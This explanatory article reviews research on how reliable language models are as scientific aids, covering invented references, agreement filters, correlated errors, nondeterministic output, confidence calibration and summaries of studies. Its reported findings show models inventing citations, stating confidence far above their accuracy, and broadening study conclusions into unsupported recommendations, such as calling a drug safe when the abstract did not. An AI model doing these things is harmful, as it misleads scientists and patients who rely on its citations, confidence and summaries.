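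Naser chose 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. For every topic, each model had to list at least eight papers. One request was for the most important and influential papers ("seminal"), and another was for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent"). Naser sent each request three times.

Software then searched for the references in three databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gave each one a score out of 100. The title counted for up to 60 points, and the authors and year for up to 20 each. Naser treated a score of 80 or more as a confirmed match and counted everything else as invented. The last column below shows the results with a threshold of 65.

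| Model | References | Invented (threshold 80) | Invented (threshold 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
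| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

These are mostly small or older models. Naser left out the largest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models now. Newer models were not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more references than Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds.

At the threshold of 80, the models invented references least often in AI (26.6%) and most often in structural engineering (50.1%). Naser suggests that the training data contain less structural engineering because much of the work in that field is in subscription journals.

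Naser instructed the models in the control prompt not to cite anything, so the lack of references in the 3,030 responses shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't establish Naser's further conclusion that models invent references only when asked for them.

### Why the invention rates are uncertain

Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, check 225 of the 69,557 references. It judged all 75 references scoring 80 or more to be real, as well as 71 of the 75 scoring 65 to 79 and 8 of the 75 scoring lower. The main rates therefore count many real papers as invented. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall rate of invented references from 41.7% to about 17%.

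The scoring can also misclassify references. A reference with the right title and year but invented authors scores 80 and counts as real, while a reference to a real paper can score too low to count if its title is slightly misworded.

Another problem is that the 69,557 references seem to include papers the models picked from a supplied list. A model is unlikely to invent a reference when it copies from a list, so including these picks probably makes the rates too low. Each model gave 1,515 responses, of which 606 answered requests for recent and seminal papers and 303 answered the control prompt. The other 606 apparently came from a prompt that listed papers and asked the model to pick five.

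This would explain why the overall invention rate Naser reports, 41.7%, is lower than the rates for both recent papers (74.1%) and seminal ones (55.0%). If those two groups made up all the references, the overall rate would have to lie between their rates. The two rates must therefore have a different denominator from the overall rate, so only the direction of the difference between them is safe to use. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent papers than for seminal ones.

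### What the two filters keep and discard

The first filter keeps a reference only if the same model gives it in at least two of three repetitions. The second keeps it only if at least three models name it.

| Where the reference appears | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| One of three repetitions | 28.6% |
| Two or three repetitions | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

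Most of the gain from using several models comes from adding a second one. The supplied lists may have inflated all the agreement figures, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often name the same ones.

Naser does not report how many references each filter discards, but we can roughly estimate the number for the repetition filter. Overall, 58.3% of references had a confirmed match, compared with 88.9% of those that passed the filter and 28.6% of those that did not. These rates imply that the filter discards about 51 of every 100 references, including 14 or 15 real ones, which is about a quarter of all the real ones. The same calculation suggests that the three-model filter discards at least 47 in 100. Both filters would probably discard a larger share if we counted each distinct reference once, because the references that pass appear several times.

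Requiring agreement probably discards obscure papers more often than famous ones, because several models are more likely to have learned the same famous paper than the same obscure one. This should strengthen an existing bias towards highly cited papers. Depending on the model, the median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A model that had learned the 2024 velorastat correction might be the only one to cite it, and the filter would then remove it.

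Checking references against databases is better than relying on agreement between answers. Naser's software took a median of 1.2 seconds to check each reference, which is probably quicker than asking a model for the whole list two more times. Agreement would be more useful for claims that a scientist can't look up so easily, but it is also less reliable for those claims.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

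Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is right if their errors are independent. Suppose three such models answer multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones, and each model is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions. All three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%, and they choose the same wrong option in only a ninth of those cases, or 0.3% of questions. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 99% of the time.

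Now suppose that all three models learned the same mistakes from the same sources, and that these mistakes affect 20% of questions. On the other 80%, each model is right 87.5% of the time and the errors are independent. Each model is still right on 70% of questions overall, but unanimity means much less:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 70% | 70% |
| All three give the right answer | 34.3% | 53.6% |
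| All three give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 20.0% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 99% | 73% |

The models with shared errors also agree more than twice as often, so they would look more trustworthy to someone who doesn't know the right answers.

Different models invent references almost independently of one another. There are so many possible false titles that two models rarely invent the same one. This may change if fake references spread through the literature, because models trained on the same papers could all learn the same fake title.

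### How often models share errors

On ordinary questions, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore doesn't make their errors independent.

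Shared errors limit how much a majority vote among models can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

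*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports similar evidence from graduate-level science. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to ten. Chance would have produced about five matches, even allowing for each model's preference for certain option letters. GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 matched on six out of 12, too few to rule out chance. Some of these "errors" may be faults in the answer key.

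Ding also shows that a model can give consistent answers for a poor reason. When the order of the options changed, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of 48 questions, so part of its apparent certainty came from the position of an answer rather than its content. Anyone who repeats a multiple-choice question to a model should shuffle the options each time.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

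Scientists also want consistency so that others can repeat their work. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, and Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

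A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The token probabilities therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and all the text after that point may differ.

He's team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so different wording doesn't always mean a different fact.

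When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, open software for running models, adopted the method within weeks.

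The fix does not cover every source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. The problem is worst in models that reason step by step, because a tiny early difference can change the rest of the reasoning and the conclusion.

### Repeated and reworded scientific questions

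Repeating a question is much less effective at exposing errors about findings than errors in references. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from published marketing and management papers was true. They counted an answer as right if it matched the original paper's result. In 2025, with GPT-5 mini, 72.9% of the hypotheses got ten right answers, 13.9% got ten wrong ones, and the remaining 13.2% got a mix.

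Overall accuracy was 80%. If a scientist kept only the hypotheses with ten identical answers, accuracy would rise to 84% (72.9 / 86.8). One reason is that the model tended to call any hypothesis true. When the study had not supported the hypothesis, the model was right only 16.4% of the time. Repetition can't reveal this bias, because the bias affects every answer in the same direction.

In *When Stability Fails* (2026), the effect of rewording varied widely between models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each selected a set of genes from experimental data, and each returned the same set every time the prompt was repeated. The researchers then made small changes to the prompt and measured how many genes the old and new sets shared, as a fraction of the smaller set. The overlap was 1.00 for Claude, 0.85 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for Gemini. Some of the changes shifted the emphasis, for example from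 effect size to statistical significance, which might also lead a careful analyst to choose different genes. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which controlled strictly for meaning, also found that rewording changed the answers of 13 models, even with no randomness in how the models chose tokens.

More recent systems that carry out whole analyses also vary from run to run. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents used simulated data to decide whether investment returns were predictable. For the three stronger models, three runs on the same data all reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases. For the older Qwen3-32B, the figure was 45% when there was no real effect and 15% when there was a weak one. Each percentage comes from only 20 datasets, so the differences among the stronger models may be due to chance.

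A model's plans can also vary when it repeats a task. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Fable 5 that planned the analysis of two physics experiments 30 times each. The plans' consistency scores were 0.61 and 0.86 for the choice of physical models, and 0.66 and 0.68 for the methods of analysis. Two laboratories that gave this agent the same instructions could therefore test different explanations of the same data.

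### Repeatable answers can hide doubt

Forcing a model to give identical answers makes work easier to repeat, but it can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to the outdated velorastat figure of 9 mmHg and 45% to the correct figure of 6 mmHg. At a temperature of zero it answers 9 every time, and a second laboratory that repeats the question will get the same error. Ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would probably include both figures, so the scientist would know to check. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more generally that a single deterministic answer hides both a model's abilities and the ways it fails. Developers can also use the agreement among sampled answers as a confidence score.

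Comparing sampled answers doesn't reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and tests for it by checking whether 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gives without sampling.

A scientist can keep some of the benefits of both approaches by sampling several answers, reporting how much they differ, and publishing all of them with the prompt, model version and settings. Other researchers can then examine the same answers even if the provider has withdrawn the model. They should also be able to reproduce the whole set on the same hardware if they use the same seed (the number that starts the random draws) and software that removes the effect of batch size.

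## Uncertainty: confidence scores tested on 685,000 scientific answers

To use agreement between sampled answers as a confidence score, a scientist needs to know whether an answer that appears in nine samples out of ten is right about 90% of the time. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested this on science and mathematics questions in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. Of the four confidence scores they compared, only answer agreement matched the models' accuracy.

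### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins:

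| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

The ECE is 2 + 3 + 7.5 = 12.5 percentage points, or 0.125.

A model can have a low ECE and still give useless scores. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right and gives a confidence of 80% every time. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero, but a scientist can't tell from the scores which 20 answers are wrong. A second model also gets 80 right, but it gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, all of them right, and 70% to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Its ECE is 10 points, yet its scores are much more useful because all 20 errors are among the answers given 70% confidence.

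Two other measures detect the difference. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for scores that separate right from wrong perfectly. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

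| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Either 90% or 70% | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

This problem occurred in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test described on the Effective Altruism Forum, where GPT-4o had the best ECE only because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against confidence as well as calculating the ECE.

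### How the researchers scored the answers

Müller and colleagues used seven datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They took 250 questions from each of six datasets and 500 from the seventh, ARC, split evenly between its easy and hard parts, so the 685,000 answers cover only 2,000 questions.

Twelve open-weight models generated ten responses to every prompt. For multiple-choice questions, a separate prompt for each of the four options asked the model to reason about whether that option was right. Each of the five multiple-choice sets produced 10,000 responses per model, and each of the three sets with numerical answers produced 2,500. That makes 57,500 responses per model, or 690,000 in total. The researchers skipped 5,000 of these for one expensive model, which left 685,000.

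They then applied four methods to the same stored responses:

- For stated confidence, they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right.
- For the probability of "true", they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose between "true" and "false". The score is the probability that the model gives to "true".
- Claim-conditioned probability compares each token with the likely alternatives. After "velorastat", the model might give "lowered" a probability of 60%, "reduced" 30% and "raised" 10%. The first two agree in meaning, so the token's score is 90%. The answer's score is the product of the scores of all its tokens.
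- Answer agreement is the share of the ten samples that reach the same final answer. If seven calculations give 4.2 joules, each of those seven gets a score of 70%.

### What further training does to token probabilities

In a separate experiment with up to 20 models, the researchers asked for just the letter of an answer and used its probability as the confidence score. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. They also tested reasoning models, which write out their working before answering.

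In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, so the scores were almost the same for every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Mistral's models were the main exception. OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after this kind of training, but had not examined how the scores themselves changed.

Base models were generally better calibrated but are not a practical alternative. On average they gave only 24% of their probability to the four letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models and 70% for reasoning models. The researchers had to rescale the four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if a base model gives B 12% and the other three letters 12% combined, B's rescaled probability is 50%. Base models also understood the tasks too poorly to be included in the test of long answers.

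Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models spread it more widely and were about as well calibrated as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues report that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on an option early in their reasoning, while the other models consider several. They suspect that training explains the difference, but the developers have not published enough detail to test this. The Magistral result is less certain because the model's reasoning often failed to finish, so the researchers had to cut it off and add a sentence telling the model to choose a letter.

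After a long piece of reasoning that ends "so the answer must be B", a model is likely to give B a high probability as the final letter, even if the argument for it was weak. Another sample might have reasoned differently and reached C, so generating the whole answer several times can reveal uncertainty that the probability of the final letter does not.

### Only agreement matched accuracy

When the models stated their confidence in long answers, they mostly gave one of a few high values. Among instruction-tuned models, these values were unrelated to accuracy, while the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. The probability the models assigned to "true" was also uninformative and often close to 100%, perhaps because they had already committed to one line of reasoning.

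Claim-conditioned probability failed because it multiplies so many numbers. The table shows the score of an answer of average length from each dataset if every token had a score of 99.9%:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Score of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 286 | 75% |
| SciQ (school science) | 553 | 58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 838 | 43% |
| SciBench (university science) | 2,302 | 10% |
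| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2,403 | 9% |

An answer can therefore get a low score just for being long.

Accuracy rose in step with the answer-agreement score on both multiple-choice and numerical questions. Hard datasets produced more varied answers, as expected. Other language models identified the final answers and grouped them. In a check on 10,000 responses, three of these models all agreed on 97.7% of the judgements, so the choice of judging model probably made little difference.

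The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can only accept or reject each option, so if seven samples accept it and three reject it, one group is right and the other is wrong. The method scores both groups, so the low end of the plot mirrors the high end. Suppose majority judgements were right 80% of the time, whatever the size of the majority. The size of a majority would then be no guide to whether to trust it, but the correlation between agreement and accuracy across the bins, one of the paper's summary measures, would still be about 0.9. Also, three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Numerical questions are a better test because they allow many different answers.

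Other research supports the main finding. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024) tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and found that agreement had a lower calibration error than existing methods that correct a model's scores afterwards. Larger samples improved calibration. But agreement may not be the best score available. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods on one open model, and the most reliable was CoCoA, which combines agreement with the model's own probabilities.

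### Semantic entropy and questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy is an earlier way of using repeated answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a paper in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

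H = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose eight of ten answers give the drop in blood pressure from velorastat as 6 mmHg, in different words, and two give it as 9 mmHg. Grouping the answers by meaning produces two groups, while comparing their exact wording might produce ten. The entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.3 if each meant something different.

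Answer agreement gives the 6 mmHg answer a score of 80%, which a tester can compare directly with accuracy, whereas an entropy of 0.50 needs converting first because it is not a probability. Müller and colleagues excluded semantic entropy mainly because they regard it as a method for single claims. Their attempts to split long scientific answers into claims often produced dozens or hundreds, many trivial, and a model would have had to assess each separately.

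Both methods assume that a model that can answer a question correctly will keep giving the same answer. This assumption fails when a question has several right answers, as Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. In their example, a model is asked 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six of its answers are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90% of the time, but acetaminophen gets a confidence score of only 30%.

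The researchers built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers and tested 15 confidence scores. The results for Llama 3.1 70B included:

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Answer agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Semantic entropy, converted to a confidence score | 60.8% | 45.2% |
| Probability of "true" | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

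Agreement differed from accuracy by only 3 points when questions had one right answer, but was 26 points too low when they had six. Confidence fell more for the larger Llama model than for the 8B version, probably because the larger model could produce more of the right answers and alternated between them. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the model's probabilities for the different answers it samples. This gave the best results on a mixture of questions, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

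Many research questions, such as which method suits a dataset or which gene to study next, have several right answers. Scientists should expect low agreement on such questions and not take it as a sign of error.

### What agreement costs and what it misses

Measuring agreement takes many tokens because the model must answer the same question several times. The average GPQA response had 2,403 tokens, so ten responses take about 24,000, whereas a stated confidence adds only a few after the answer. Qwen3's reasoning model averaged 6,827 tokens per response. At that length, scoring all four options of one GPQA question with ten samples each would take about 273,000 tokens.

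Ten samples also give only a rough score. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer will usually appear in five to nine of ten samples. This matters little when an evaluator averages over thousands of questions, but for a scientist with one question, the difference between 70% and 80% is not very meaningful.

Every question in the experiment had a known answer that software could check. A literature summary has no single final answer to count, and splitting it into claims requires the kind of extra computation that led the researchers to avoid semantic entropy. Agreement between answers is also misleading when a model repeats the same mistake, as ChatGPT did on some of the hypotheses that Cicek and colleagues tested.

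The method helps little with most of the other properties. Repeated sampling also measures consistency, but it does not supply a source, reveal that the velorastat trial included nobody over 65, or show that a figure is out of date.

### Calibration of leading models in 2026

The models that Müller and colleagues tested came out between mid-2024 and August 2025. Some newer models state their confidence more usefully. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

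By late 2026, some leading models were underconfident on scientific data. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about changes in land seen in satellite images. The table compares their average stated confidence with their accuracy:

| Model | Calculated from recorded data: confidence | Accuracy | Needing a map: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
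| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 94.5% | 84% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest gap of these models on the first kind of question, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-6 Astra's (AUROC 0.79 against 0.78). On the map questions, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, fell by more than 25 points, but its confidence barely dropped.

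Other tasks produced overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where models answered questions as agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. When six models guessed authors' ages in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), their confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

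The largest gap came from open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance for each one and then spent up to three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were unclear, badly worded or already solved. The results for the other 87 were:

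| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 problems, and it solved nine. Solving nine is impressive, but the calibration was very poor, with an ECE of 0.513. Part of the gap may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems with high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high.

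The estimates were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time should therefore start with the highest estimates, but not expect most of those attempts to succeed.

A user can sometimes correct miscalibrated scores with past results. If a model's answers with a confidence score of 71% have been right 94% of the time, the user can read 71% as 94%. But the correction only works for similar questions. Someone who learned from satellite data that confidence scores are too low would be badly misled about conjectures.

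### A model's confidence and the certainty of the evidence

A model's confidence in an answer is separate from experts' ratings of the evidence for a finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) bases its confidence levels on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. GRADE, a system used in many medical guidelines, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and assessors lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results, a wide confidence interval or participants who differ from the patients in question.

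Velorastat has one trial, which had an interval of 2 to 10 mmHg and included a clinic that used faulty cuffs. Assessors might well rate this evidence as moderate or low, and even lower for an 82-year-old.

Agreement among a model's answers can't replace an expert rating. Ten identical answers may come from one weak trial that the model has learned well, while a well-studied effect may produce ten different figures because the trials used different doses. Asking the model for a rating is also unreliable, as Lacombe and colleagues found with IPCC labels and Tayebi Arasteh with medical grades.

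Models did much better on the IPCC labels when they could search, so a system should look up a published rating where one exists and report it separately from the model's confidence. For example, it could report 95% confidence that it has quoted a guideline correctly, along with the guideline's own rating of the evidence as low certainty.

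## Contextualisation: summaries that claim more than the study found

A summary can cite the right paper and give the right figure but still leave out who took part in the study and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models broaden findings in this way. They compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. Each source was in the prompt, so the models did not have to find or remember anything.

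### What counts as a broad conclusion

Suppose that the corrected velorastat abstract ends like this:

> Among 412 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure, velorastat lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks.

A model then summarises it:

> Velorastat lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension, and doctors should consider prescribing it.

This summary contains all three of the changes that the researchers looked for:

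| Change | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A generic claim replaces a qualified one | "412 adults aged 40 to 65" | "people with hypertension" |
| The present tense replaces the past | "lowered" | "lowers" |
| A recommendation replaces a finding | "lowered … more than placebo" | "doctors should consider prescribing it" |

A generic claim is about a whole category and contains no number or word such as "some" or "most". For example, "Children like sweets" leaves open how many children do. The researchers counted a text's conclusion as broad if it had at least one of the three features.

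In one real example, an abstract reported that two specific doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the abstract's conclusion did not mention safety.

### How often the models broadened a conclusion

The table covers 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, and 20 of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion. It shows how many summaries had a broad conclusion under each of three prompts: a plain request, a request to work "step by step", and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

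| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The other four models received only the plain request for these abstracts. They ranged from 19 for Claude 2 to 51 for Llama 2.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures come from subtracting the 20 original conclusions that were already broad from the numbers in the table. They understate how often the models overgeneralise when they can, because a model can't broaden those 20. When told to avoid inaccuracies, Llama 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 conclusions it could have broadened, or 91%.

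For the four older models, the researchers also counted each type of change. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. For these models, the overall rate therefore in effect measures how often the tense changed.

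Scientists also write broad conclusions. Another 100 abstracts, from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, included 88 that were already broad. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI draw conclusions about AI as a whole from tests of particular models. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to do the same from such texts. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during fine-tuning may prefer ones that sound widely applicable.

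### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full medical articles and compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which serves doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

Both the paper and the university's article describe the models as "nearly five times" as likely to draw a broad conclusion, which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 of the 100 human summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to about 76 of 100 model summaries (3.23/4.23), not quite twice as many.

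The ratio also varied greatly between models. In the paper's regression, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, so a useful summary can evidently stay within a study's limits.

### Temperature and the request for accuracy

The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception.

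Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test the idea. The instruction also doesn't mention scope, so a model could treat "velorastat lowers blood pressure" as accurate and leave it unchanged. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

### Whether a summary should be broader than the abstract

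In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the abstract is the wrong standard for judging summaries. Abstracts are short and cautious, while readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, as a paper's discussion section does. On this view, some of the "overgeneralisations" are ordinary scientific inference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported any particular claim.

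Abstracts may state a paper's main result more strongly than the discussion does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals the claims were weakest in the discussion, and in the humanities and social science journals they were about equally strong throughout. The ratings measured how strong the claims were, not how broad, but a model that can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper may start from an inflated claim.

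The objection is stronger about detail, since a lay reader probably doesn't need the word "systolic" or the number of participants. But a summary can drop such details and still keep the limits that affect what the reader does. For example, "In a three-month trial, velorastat slightly lowered high blood pressure in middle-aged adults" keeps those limits and is one word shorter than the broad summary above.

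### How laypeople, scientists and models read generic claims

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different readers interpret such sentences. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and also ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each. Every conclusion appeared in a generic, past-tense or hedged version, and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

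Biomedical researchers rated generic claims 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower. A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may therefore mean something narrower than a lay reader understands. ChatGPT-5 rated the claims 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher, but these ratings are weaker evidence of how the models would summarise a paper, because rating a sentence is a different task from writing one.

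Changing a claim from generic to past tense helped laypeople less than scientists, lowering psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Utrecht University passes on the researchers' advice to use prompts that require the past tense. Such prompts would improve a model's score on the 2025 test, but many lay readers might still apply the finding too widely. Stating the participants' ages would probably help more, though the experiment did not test this.

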